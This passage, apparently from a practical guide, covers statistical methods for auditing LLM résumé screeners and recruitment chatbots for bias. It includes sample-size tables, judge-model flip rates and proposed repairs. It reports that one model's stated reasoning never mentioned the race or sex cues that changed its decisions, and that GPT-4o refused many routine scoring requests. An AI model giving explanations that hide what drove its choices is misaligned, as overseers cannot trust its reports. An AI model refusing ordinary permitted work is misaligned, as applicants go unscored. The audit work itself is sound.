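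These effects are unlikely to be the same size in a real screening tool. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the candidate's sex or race outright and gave no other background, so the models had almost nothing else to base their answers on. They were also recommending jobs to people rather than screening applicants.

The idea is still useful because an employer can change an advert more easily than a model. The warehouse firm could run its pairs once with its real advert, which asks for a "dominant, competitive leader", and once with a plain description of the duties. If the gap appears only with the real advert, the firm has found the problem and can probably fix it by rewriting the advert.

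### Counting the pairs that split

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs with a split decision, which statisticians call discordant.

Gao and colleagues used it in their callback experiment. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points came from *b* = 953 pairs that favoured the white candidate and *c* = 443 that favoured the Black one, out of 24,024. If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly, like coin tosses, with around 698 on each side. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from even:

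(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so 186 leaves no real doubt that the names mattered.

The same gap easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, and would do so even if GPT-3.5 had called back far fewer than 91% of candidates. At an average callback rate of 60%, about 61.1% of white candidates and 58.9% of Black candidates would be called back, an impact ratio of about 0.97. The gap would fail the rule only if the callback rate for white candidates were below 10.6%. An employer therefore needs both measures, because the impact ratio shows how large the difference is relative to the pass rate, and McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it.

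It should also report the share of pairs that split, because splits in opposite directions can cancel out, as GPT-oss-120b's nearly did.

The "− 1" in the formula is a correction that makes the test more cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions and finds that the corrected one is noticeably worse at detecting real differences. The choice makes no practical difference with 1,396 split pairs, but it can decide the result of a small audit. If 14 pairs favour men and 5 favour women, the uncorrected statistic is 4.26, significant at the usual 5% level, and the corrected one is 3.37, which is not. The firm should also choose the version in advance.

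The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they repeated the analysis with each posting as the unit, and their conclusions held. An employer that makes 1,000 pairs from ten résumés has much less information than 1,000 independent pairs would provide, because a quirk in one résumé affects 100 pairs. Writing more résumés and using each one less often is better.

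### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the employer wants to detect and on how often pairs split. The usual formula also appears in medical research that compares two screening tests on the same patients, such as *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*:

*n* = [(1.96 × √*s* + 0.84 × √(*s* − *d*²)) ÷ *d*]²

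Here *s* is the share of pairs that split and *d* is the gap. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If 10% of pairs split and the firm wants to detect a gap of 3 points, then

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.315) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 870 pairs.

The shorter calculation used earlier for the warehouse firm's chatbot, 7.85 × *s* ÷ *d*², gives almost the same answer. Other combinations need very different numbers:

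| Share of pairs that split | 5-point gap | 3-point gap | 1-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 155 | 430 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 625 | 1,740 | 15,700 |

Detecting a gap one third the size takes about nine times as many pairs. Even 7,850 pairs may be practical for a résumé tool, because each application is a single request to the model. For a voice chatbot, each pair requires two full interviews, so the firm may have to limit the test to detecting larger gaps and say so in its report.

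The tester will not know the split share beforehand, but a pilot of 100 or 200 pairs gives a rough estimate. The free program G*Power can then do the calculation. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains which settings to use.

### Testing many groups at once

An audit usually involves more than one comparison. If the warehouse firm compares five groups with a reference group at four decision points, it makes 20 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, a perfectly fair tool has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least one.

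The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the firm's 20 results would then count as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.0025. *Fairness Is Not Enough* used this method on the grounds that a false accusation of bias is serious. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a tester reports as significant.

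Strict corrections can harm applicants by making real bias harder to detect. The more comparisons a firm adds, the larger a gap has to be to count as significant, so a firm that wanted to pass could hide a real problem by adding dozens of irrelevant tests. A stricter threshold also needs more data. With 20 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, the example would need about 1,660 pairs instead of 870. A reasonable compromise is to name a few main comparisons in advance, correct only for those, and treat any other gap as a reason for a second test with new pairs.

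Roy and colleagues' name tests show why a second test is useful. Surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, made no significant difference overall, but individual scores differed sharply. For one software job, GPT-OSS gave the same résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected category, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other examples, the protected surname scored higher. Anyone searching thousands of scores will find pairs like these, so they are not evidence of caste bias, but they do show how unstable single scores can be.

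The researchers also tested ten groups of first names, male and female, associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. They made 45 comparisons between groups in each condition. After correction, three of the models had no significant differences, but Nemotron had 29. For one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The study's overall finding of little or no name bias is therefore fair for three of the models but understates the bias in Nemotron, and an employer that had chosen Nemotron would need to investigate further.

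### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Suppose the firm tests only 200 pairs, and the tool favours men in 11 and women in 9. The gap is 1 percentage point, which is far from statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3.4 points in favour of women to 5.4 points in favour of men. The provider might announce that the tool shows no bias, but a test this small could easily miss a gap that would disadvantage hundreds of applicants a year.

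The same mistake can occur when comparing two results. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment, changing the advert had a significant effect for women but not for men. This does not establish that the two effects differ, which would require testing one directly against the other.

To show that a tool treats groups about equally, the employer needs an equivalence test. The employer sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and accepts the tool only if the whole confidence interval, usually the 90% one, lies within that limit. If there is no true gap and the tool decides differently for the two applicants in 10% of pairs, an 80% chance of passing requires about 950 pairs with a limit of 3 percentage points, or about 8,600 with a limit of 1 point. This rightly places the burden of proof on the employer, since a small, uninformative test fails instead of passing.

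Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons, and then tested whether the data ruled out differences above set limits. They took these limits from the gaps reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. When the models rated job applicants one at a time, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than white candidates on the five-point scale. The data ruled out a difference above 0.084 points, just inside the limit of 0.090.

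When the models ranked applicants, the first results were too imprecise to rule out a gap at the limit of 0.067 places. The researchers collected four times as many additional rankings and then ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. They did not extend the ranking tests for lending and triage, so a gap as large as the limit remains possible there.

They also tested whether their method could find known bias by planting artificial gaps of several sizes in the triage rankings and running the usual analysis. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. An employer can do a similar test with a spreadsheet by changing 3% of the women's passes to fails, giving the file to whoever analyses the results, and seeing whether they notice.

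A tool passes a paired test if the interval lies within the limit and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive and the firm needs more pairs. GPT-3.5, whose race gap has an interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points, would pass on race with a limit of 3 points and fail with a limit of 1.

Such a gap is still disparate treatment, whatever limit the firm wrote down, so passing does not make it harmless or lawful. The firm should look for the cause even if the gap is small.

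## Testing the conversation

In a paired test of a résumé screener, each document gets one score. A chatbot is harder to test because each reply changes what comes next. If an applicant tells the warehouse firm's chatbot that she has done "some" night shifts, it may ask how many, move on, or warn her that nights are hard. By the fifth message, two applicants with the same facts could be having quite different conversations. Testers also have no single outcome to compare, since a missing fact, a missed follow-up or a poor summary can each hurt an applicant's chances.

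The chatbot words its replies differently each time, even for the same applicant. Signals of group membership build up during the conversation, from the name at the start to the phrasing of every answer and a passing mention of a first job in 1989. Many differences in the chatbot's replies are harmless, such as writing "Great, thanks" to one person and "Thank you" to another.

The firm therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter, then hold enough conversations to distinguish them from ordinary variation. Published audits of live recruitment chatbots are scarce, and Eightfold's audit reported only scores. The steps below follow the three steps for testing decisions and draw on research on AI interviewers, customer service and contact centres.

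### Step four: turn each harm into a count

For each way the chatbot could disadvantage someone, the firm chooses an event that it can count.

| Feared harm | What to count | Who or what counts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less information | How many of five listed job facts the applicant hears | LLM judge |
| Fewer second chances | Follow-ups that invite her to add to a short answer | LLM judge |
| Pointless questioning | Questions the chatbot repeats after she has answered | LLM judge |
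| Discouragement | Remarks suggesting that she should not apply or would not cope | LLM judge, then a person |
| Ignored request for an adjustment | Whether the chatbot offers an alternative or passes the request on | A person |
| Lost applicants | Chats that end early, and which side ended them | System log |
| Worse outcome | Applicants passed on to a recruiter | System log |

A count of all follow-ups would mix questions that help an applicant with questions that challenge her, so the firm should count the two separately. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared AI interviewers built for research by counting similar features, including leading questions, unclear questions and supportive remarks. They warn that such counts describe an interview but don't always show whether it was good.

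Researchers read the interviews that participants had rated worst and found that repetition was the most common failure, which supports counting repeated questions in an audit. One participant told the interviewer, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." A chatbot that often misunderstands people with a certain accent or way of writing could repeat questions to them far more than to others.

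Measuring tone with word lists takes less work. In their study of career advice, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues chose 18 hedging expressions in advance and counted how many appeared per 100 words. Anyone can repeat the count, but it ignores context. Their list of negative terms includes "risk", which a warehouse chatbot would use whenever it explained the safety rules. The firm can use word lists to find transcripts worth reading, but it should not treat the totals as evidence of harm.

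A firm can reasonably count a difference as harm if it leaves an applicant worse informed, less able to show what she can do, or less likely to continue. As in step one, the firm should set its limits before it runs any chats.

### Step five: build matched applicants

The warehouse firm writes 20 applicant profiles for the shift supervisor job, each with a fact sheet. One applicant, for example, managed nine people on a night shift for four years, holds a forklift licence, took eight months off to care for her father, and can work any night except Thursday. Her sheet marks which facts she will volunteer and which she will give only if the chatbot asks. If she volunteered everything, a missed follow-up question would not hurt her application, and the test could not detect it.

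Most of the profiles should be borderline, because a strong applicant may pass even if the interview goes badly. In their study of résumé summaries, Nghiem and colleagues found that changing the name was more likely to change the wording substantially when the résumé listed more jobs. In most cases, a substantial change was less likely when the applicant fitted the job well.

The firm then makes three versions of each applicant:

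- an English name and standard English;
- a Hispanic name and the same standard English;
- a Hispanic name and the phrasing of someone who learned English after Spanish, such as "I had nine persons in my charge" for "I managed nine people".

If one version changes only the name, the firm can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the phrasing. People who use this phrasing themselves should write or check it, because a model told to imitate a group may produce a caricature. The firm can test the effect of age in the same way, by having the applicant mention when she started work.

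The firm should set a standard for how the chatbot handles requests for disability adjustments instead of comparing groups, because applicants who don't need an adjustment have no equivalent request to make. For example, if a deaf applicant asks to type her answers, the chatbot should always let her do so or pass her to a person.

#### Who plays the applicant

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
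| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed script | High, because the replies never change | Low, because replies stop making sense after an unexpected question | Very low |
| Replayed transcript | High, because the history is fixed | Medium, but it tests only one message at a time | Very low |
| Model with a fact sheet | Medium, because the facts are fixed but the wording varies | Medium | Low |
| Human tester | Low, because people forget and improvise | High | High |

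A fixed script suits short exchanges, such as asking about pay or requesting an adjustment. To replay a transcript, the tester cuts off a finished chat after, say, the sixth answer, changes the applicant's name or phrasing throughout, and has the chatbot write its next message 50 times for each version. This shows whether the applicant's identity affects the next question, because the conversations are otherwise the same up to that point. This works only if the provider lets outsiders submit a conversation history.

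For full interviews, auditors can use either models or people to play the candidates. Ivey and colleagues paid their human participants $15 an hour. At that rate, 600 half-hour interviews would cost $4,500 in pay, plus the cost of finding people with the right accents and backgrounds.

#### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Ivey and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. They gave each simulated participant a short biography, 200 "memories", and a low, medium or high level of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose sensitive information. Five AI interviewers then interviewed simulated participants and 450 real people about weight management, Asian American politics, and AI at work. The researchers compared the interviewers' performance on 12 measures. The average correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.86, where 1 would mean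 they rose and fell together perfectly.

The correlation was lower for participants' overall experience (0.67) and comfort (0.60). Real people who disliked a question often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards, while simulated participants told the interviewer, which then changed the subject. A chatbot could therefore seem more considerate in simulation than it is with real applicants.

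Studies in other fields have found larger differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI customer service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered everything at once and put up with the agent's mistakes. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search tool wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Better prompts changed the averages, but a classifier shown one real and one simulated session still told them apart at least 85% of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap.

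These findings are compatible, because a simulator can be too polite and wordy with every interviewer and still correctly show which one is better. But a bias audit compares how one chatbot treats different applicants, and none of these studies tested whether simulated people reproduce differences in treatment. If the simulated applicants explain themselves unusually well, the chatbot will have fewer chances to misunderstand them, and the audit will probably understate those differences.

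The firm can reduce the problem by limiting replies to the length its real applicants write and making some applicants terse or impatient. Each profile should be equally talkative in all three versions. Otherwise the simulator might make one group chattier, and the chatbot would appear to treat that group differently. The tester should also check each transcript against the fact sheet. If the chatbot never asked about the forklift licence, that is a finding about the chatbot. If it asked and the simulated applicant forgot, the tester should discard the chat and record how often this happened in each version.

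A small group of human testers, perhaps 30 to 60, can then do the same interviews. If the chatbot treats them very differently from the simulated applicants, the firm should not rely on the simulation. The firm should ask the testers afterwards whether they felt any discomfort, since they may not mention it in the chat.

### Step six: repeat the chats and analyse them by applicant

The firm runs ten chats for each version of each profile. With 20 profiles and three versions of each, that makes 600 chats, or 200 per version. The repeats show how much the chats vary when the applicant stays the same. If ten chats with the same version of an applicant produce anything from two to five job facts, a one-fact gap between single chats with two different versions is not evidence that the chatbot treats the versions differently.

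Suppose the firm labels the chats as described in step seven and gets these invented results:

| Measure | English name, standard English | Hispanic name, standard English | Hispanic name, second-language English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job facts heard, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Invitations to add to a short answer, per chat | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Repeated questions, per chat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
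| Chats the chatbot ended early, out of 200 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Applicants passed on, out of 200 | 120 | 118 | 102 |

The name made almost no difference, but the phrasing apparently did. To check whether chance could explain this, the firm compares the two versions with Hispanic names, profile by profile. For each of the 20 profiles, it subtracts the average number of facts heard in second-language English from the average in standard English. If the 20 gaps average 0.5 facts with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is

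0.5 ± 2.09 × 0.6 ÷ √20, or about 0.2 to 0.8 facts.

The 2.09 is the usual multiplier for a sample of 20. The interval excludes zero, so the chatbot probably tells these applicants less. The gap in applicants passed on is 8 percentage points. If that gap varies between profiles with a standard deviation of 22 points, its interval runs from about −2 to 18, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

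#### Why messages are the wrong unit

Analysing messages individually can overstate the evidence of bias, because messages in the same chat may not be independent. Suppose the chatbot sends 20 messages per chat, or 4,000 for each version, and 40 of those sent to the second-language applicants are discouraging, compared with 20 for the standard-English ones. If every message were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

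But suppose that two profiles, both with a long career break, account for 26 of the 40 but only 3 of the 20 in the standard-English version. The other 18 profiles then account for 14 of the 40 and 17 of the 20, so there is no sign that the chatbot discourages second-language speakers in general. The firm does have reason to investigate how the chatbot treats career breaks when applicants explain them in imperfect English.

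Analysing by profile avoids this mistake. When the counts are too uneven for the simple formula, the firm can draw 20 profiles at random with replacement, keep all of each profile's chats, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues resampled their 30 prompts in the same way, but they collected only one reply for each combination of prompt and identity, so they could not measure how much a model's tone varied between identical requests.

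#### More profiles or more repeats

With *k* profiles and *m* chats per version of each, the uncertainty in the average gap is

standard error = √[(*B* + *W* ÷ *m*) ÷ *k*]

*B* is the variance of the true gap across profiles, and *W* is the variance from luck in a single pair of chats. If each applicant has about a 50% chance of being passed on, *W* is 0.5. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across profiles, *B* is 0.01. The table compares three ways to spread 200 chats per version.

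| Profiles | Chats per version of each | Standard error | Gap the test has an 80% chance of detecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40 | 6.7 points | About 25 points |
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 points | About 16 points |
| 100 | 2 | 5.1 points | About 14 points |

Using very few profiles wastes most of the effort. Increasing the number of profiles from 20 to 100 helps only a little, and with two chats per profile the firm could no longer tell whether a particular applicant reliably gets a bad interview or was unlucky once.

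None of these designs would reliably detect a 3-point gap in who gets passed on. A test of 600 chats is much better at detecting differences in facts, follow-ups and repeated questions, because each chat gives a finer measurement of these than a yes or no.

#### Rare remarks

Some of a chatbot's worst remarks may be rare. Suppose that in 1 of every 200 chats it tells an applicant that the job may not suit someone with young children. With 20,000 applicants a year, about 100 would read that remark. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test chats is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

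| Test chats | Chance of seeing the remark at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 600 | 95% |

If a chatbot makes a biased remark in 0.5% of chats, a firm that runs 100 test chats will probably not see one. If 600 chats contain no such remark, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of chats gives this approximate limit.

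The limit is 1.5% for applicants who use second-language English, because only 200 of the 600 chats used it. If the judge that searches the transcripts misses three remarks in ten, the 600 chats count as only 420, and the overall limit rises to 0.7%. If no profile mentions children, the remark may never appear. The firm should therefore add some chats designed to provoke such remarks, in which applicants mention a pregnancy, a prayer break or a bad back. Those chats can show that a remark is possible, but not how often it occurs with ordinary applicants.

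Comparing how often rare remarks occur in each group is usually impractical. The firm would need about 4,700 chats per group to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200. It should instead treat even one serious remark as a fault, whoever received it.

### Step seven: label the text and test the judge

Six hundred interviews may contain 12,000 chatbot messages, too many for most firms to read. An LLM judge can label them, but people have to check its accuracy.

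At least two people should label a sample of chats without knowing which version each came from. They will not always agree. In the study by Dammu and colleagues, all three annotators gave the same rating 63% of the time, and at least two did 94% of the time. If the labelers cannot agree on what counts as a discouraging remark, the firm should rewrite the definition before it concludes that the judge is wrong.

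Simple accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If 2% of messages are discouraging, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Researchers often instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ivey and colleagues had three people with experience in qualitative research label 100 interview excerpts. Agreement on the interviewer's behaviour ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 among the three people, and from 0.60 to 0.80 between the judge and their middle rating. The judge therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another, which is as much as a firm can reasonably expect.

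The firm should write the judge's instructions using one set of labelled chats and measure its accuracy on another. Dammu and colleagues tried 31 prompts on the same labelled conversations and kept the best one, so the accuracy they report for it is probably a little higher than it would be on new conversations. They also found that asking for a rating on a four-point scale and converting it to yes or no worked better than asking for a yes or no directly.

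#### A judge can create a gap

Even an accurate judge can bias the results if it makes more mistakes with one group. Suppose the chatbot discourages 10 of 200 standard-English speakers and 10 of 200 second-language speakers, and the judge finds 9 of the 10 in each group. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the other chats with standard-English speakers and 6% of those with second-language speakers. The firm would then count about 13 discouraging chats with standard-English speakers and 20 with second-language speakers, although the actual number was 10 in both groups.

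The best evidence that judges behave like this comes from contact centres, where companies use LLMs to grade recorded calls. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed something about the agent that should not matter and asked again. Their measure, the flip rate, is the share of answers that changed.

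To make the new versions, the researchers swapped names and pronouns or added short phrases such as "Gracias" or "God bless". Claude 4 Sonnet then checked whether each version kept the original meaning. It rejected 20% of the versions that changed ethnicity or religion, which shows how easily such edits can change more than the tester intended. People checked the versions that passed and found that at least 98% had kept their meaning.

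| What changed in the transcript | Average flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name and language suggesting ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Name suggesting religion | 6.3% |
| Name and language suggesting religion | 9.2% |
| Name and pronouns suggesting sex | 6.8% |
| Formality of the agent's wording | 7.1% |
| Notes from earlier coaching added | 16.4% |

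Changing the name flipped only about 2 percentage points more answers than a rerun did. Language cues had a larger effect, but they also changed more of the text. The formality test roughly estimates how much rewording matters by itself. Its rate of 7.1% is well below the 9.7% for names and language that suggested ethnicity.

A model's flip rate can only be interpreted alongside its reruns. DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.9%, but it also changed 9.0% of its answers when rerun on identical input, so most of its flips were probably random. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar flip rate, 10.6%, but never changed its answer on a rerun. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate, 5.4%, and changed 1.3% of its answers on reruns. It was also used to decide which versions kept their meaning, which may have lowered its flip rate.

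A judge model that usually agrees with human graders can still change its verdict depending on who the applicant is. GPT-4o-mini and one configuration of GPT-5-mini matched human graders about equally often (79% and 81%), but their flip rates were 10.9% and 6.3%. Telling models to be fair lowered the flip rate by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven of the eight models tested and raised it slightly in the other.

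The study is a limited guide to hiring. All three researchers are affiliated with Observe.AI, which makes contact-centre software. They tested models grading finished calls, but a recruitment audit also has to test a chatbot during a live conversation. The study's flip rates also count changes in either direction equally, so they do not show which group was disadvantaged.

The warehouse firm can copy the method in an afternoon. It collects 200 chatbot messages with the answers that prompted them, changes the applicant's name or phrasing, and has the judge label both versions. It then counts how many labels change in each direction and compares those counts with the changes that appear when the judge labels the same messages again. If the applicant's name or phrasing affects the labels, the firm can show the judge only the chatbot's side of the chat, though some remarks make no sense without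 the answer before them. A person should read every chat that the judge flags as seriously discouraging, plus a random sample of the rest from each version.

### Step eight: see whether decisions change

Differences in a conversation matter most if they affect who gets the job. The firm therefore gives the finished transcripts to whatever comes next, which in this case is software that writes a summary, rates the applicant and decides whether to pass her on. By changing one part of the transcript at a time, it can find out where the 8-point gap arises. It might get these results, which are again invented:

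| What the software receives | Share passed on |
| --- | --- |
| Chats in standard English, under either name | 59% |
| Chats in second-language English, under either name | 51% |
| The second-language chats, with the applicant's answers rewritten in standard English | 53% |

Swapping the name changes nothing, so the rating software does not react to it. Rewriting the answers recovers only 2 of the 8 points, so the software's reaction to imperfect English explains only a small part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the interview, where the chatbot repeated questions and invited these applicants less often to add to their answers, so they never got to mention some of their experience. Improving the rating software would not help them much. The firm needs many more chats to be confident about differences of a few points, and people should check that the rewritten answers keep their meaning.

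The firm should also have recruiters make the same decision from a sample of the summaries, since details that affect a recruiter's decision may not affect the software's, and vice versa. It should check the facts in each summary separately from the opinion of the applicant, because Nghiem and colleagues found that the opinions varied much more. Most of the large changes occurred in summaries that also varied on a rerun, so they suggest generating each summary twice under the same name and having a person review those that differ a lot. The firm does not need to know anyone's race or sex to use this check.

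The coaching notes had the largest effect in the contact-centre study, and a hiring process can contain similar notes. If the interviewing chatbot or the rating software receives an earlier résumé score or a recruiter's comment, this may affect how it judges everything the applicant says. A small gap in the résumé ranking could then carry over into the interview rating, where it would look like independent evidence. The firm can test for this by running the same transcripts with a favourable note, an unfavourable note and no note.

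### What such a test cannot show

Simulated applicants cannot show how a real person would react to the chatbot. Someone who gets a lukewarm answer about night shifts may accept another job, while a simulated applicant will normally continue to the end of the conversation. The firm can count lukewarm answers in simulations, but it needs real applicants to measure how many people those answers drive away.

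The test is also weakest for some of the people most at risk. Ivey and colleagues left mental and physical impairments out of their simulation because they are complex and the stakes are high. A model that types fluent answers cannot show how well a voice chatbot handles a stutter or a deaf accent. To test that, the firm needs recordings of people with those disabilities or paid testers who have them, though a few dozen people cannot represent everyone.

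An interview that treats candidates equally may still be a poor way to choose supervisors. Zhao and Wei argue that each broader claim about a recruitment system needs its own evidence, and that completing a task does not show that a system selects the right people.

Finally, auditors who rely on counts will miss any problem they didn't think to count. The easiest way to guard against this is to read 50 transcripts from start to finish without a checklist. Some of the readers should come from the groups the firm worries the chatbot may treat unfairly.

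## Acting on the results: repairs, human review and the decision to launch

When a test finds a gap between groups, the employer should first check that the test did not create it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used nine open models to compare pairs of résumés 41,717 times. When the models had to pick one résumé from each pair, the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The paper attributes that figure to the answer format and the order of the résumés, not to real bias. An employer that tried to correct such a gap could create a real one. If the gap remains when the tester reverses the order and allows ties, the employer can look for a repair.

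### Removing names and other clues

Deleting the name is the simplest repair. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models each scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with every résumé appearing under 12 men's and 12 women's names. The women's versions averaged 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Replacing the name with a placeholder inevitably removed almost all of that difference, because it made the men's and women's versions identical.

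The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it, apparently by triggering the model's safety filter. In a real hiring system, a refusal could leave an applicant without a score.

Real résumés also contain clues other than names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men or women. Models could infer ethnicity and sex from these details almost perfectly. Across 18 models, the versions typical of Chinese and white men generally did best, and those typical of Indian and Malay applicants did worst. When a model compared each version with the original résumé, the best-treated group won about 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated one.

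The models inferred ethnicity mainly from languages, and sex mainly from activities and hobbies. An employer could delete everyone's hobbies without losing much useful information, but it would need to keep languages for jobs that require a second one. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real ones probably have a smaller effect.

### Telling the model to ignore group membership

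Hoffstedde and colleagues also told the models to disregard the candidate's name and sex. The average gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could easily explain. Llama 3.3 had a significant gap only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

An anti-bias instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview applicants based on real IT résumés with names that signalled race and sex. They tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the race and sex gaps close to zero.

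The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's race gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for one combination of model, context and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

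When the prompt included details about Meta, telling the three commercial models to reason before they answered removed the race gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Employers therefore have to test such an instruction with the exact company description and selection rule they will use.

Reading the model's explanations is not a reliable safeguard either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signals of race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In the study by Tan and colleagues, asking for a brief explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, although some models improved. In the test by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking for one made models less likely to hire candidates overall.

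*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a partial replication, supports the finding about gaps. It used Karvonen and Marks's résumés to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which the original study had not covered. Every model had at least one gap of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women or Black candidates where its reasoning cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. Some models cited race or sex more often than that, so an explanation can reveal bias, but one that mentions neither does not rule it out.

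### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As an LLM processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black and white people, using a separate set of invented scenarios. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the model separates the groups. They then moved every new activation, *v*, to the midpoint between the groups, *b*:

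*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages 5. The edit sets every applicant's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for both race and sex, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

In the four edited open models, the gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse or Emory.

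| Model | Score on a general knowledge exam before the edit | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

These losses are mostly small, but the exam does not show whether an edited model can still recognize the better applicant. An employer would have to test that again.

The edit requires access to a model's internals, so a provider that runs an open model could apply it, but an employer whose chatbot runs on a closed model such as Claude or GPT cannot. The study tested the edit only for race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), not for age or disability.

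No one seems to have published a replication of the edit on newer models, and related work gives reason for caution. *DSO* (2025), a study of models that interpret images, reports that existing methods of this kind struggle to equalize outcomes between groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals linked to hiring differed between groups even when hiring rates did not. An employer should therefore judge an edit by the decisions the model makes afterwards, not by its activations.

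### Repairing the conversation

Researchers have tested fewer repairs for chatbots. In the invented example, the warehouse firm's chatbot served second-language speakers worse. The firm could try these changes:

- **Approved answers.** The chatbot sends everyone the same five facts about the job at the start, and answers later questions from text the firm has checked. This prevents it from improvising a discouraging reply, but it may still misunderstand an unusual question and send the wrong answer.
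- **Fixed questions.** Everyone gets the same questions, plus one standard request for an example after any short answer. Applicants lose the follow-ups that might have revealed an unusual strength.
- **A separate scorer.** The scoring software sees the questions and answers but not the name, the résumé score or the interviewer's comments. This guards against the effect that earlier coaching notes had on the judges in the contact-centre study. A separate scorer cannot recover experience that the interviewer never asked about.
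- **Factual summaries.** The summary lists what the applicant said and leaves out the sentence on how well she fits the job, which is where Nghiem and colleagues found most of the variation between names. The recruiter then has to do more of the judging.

No published study appears to show how much any of these changes reduces bias in a live LLM interview, so the firm would have to measure the effect itself.

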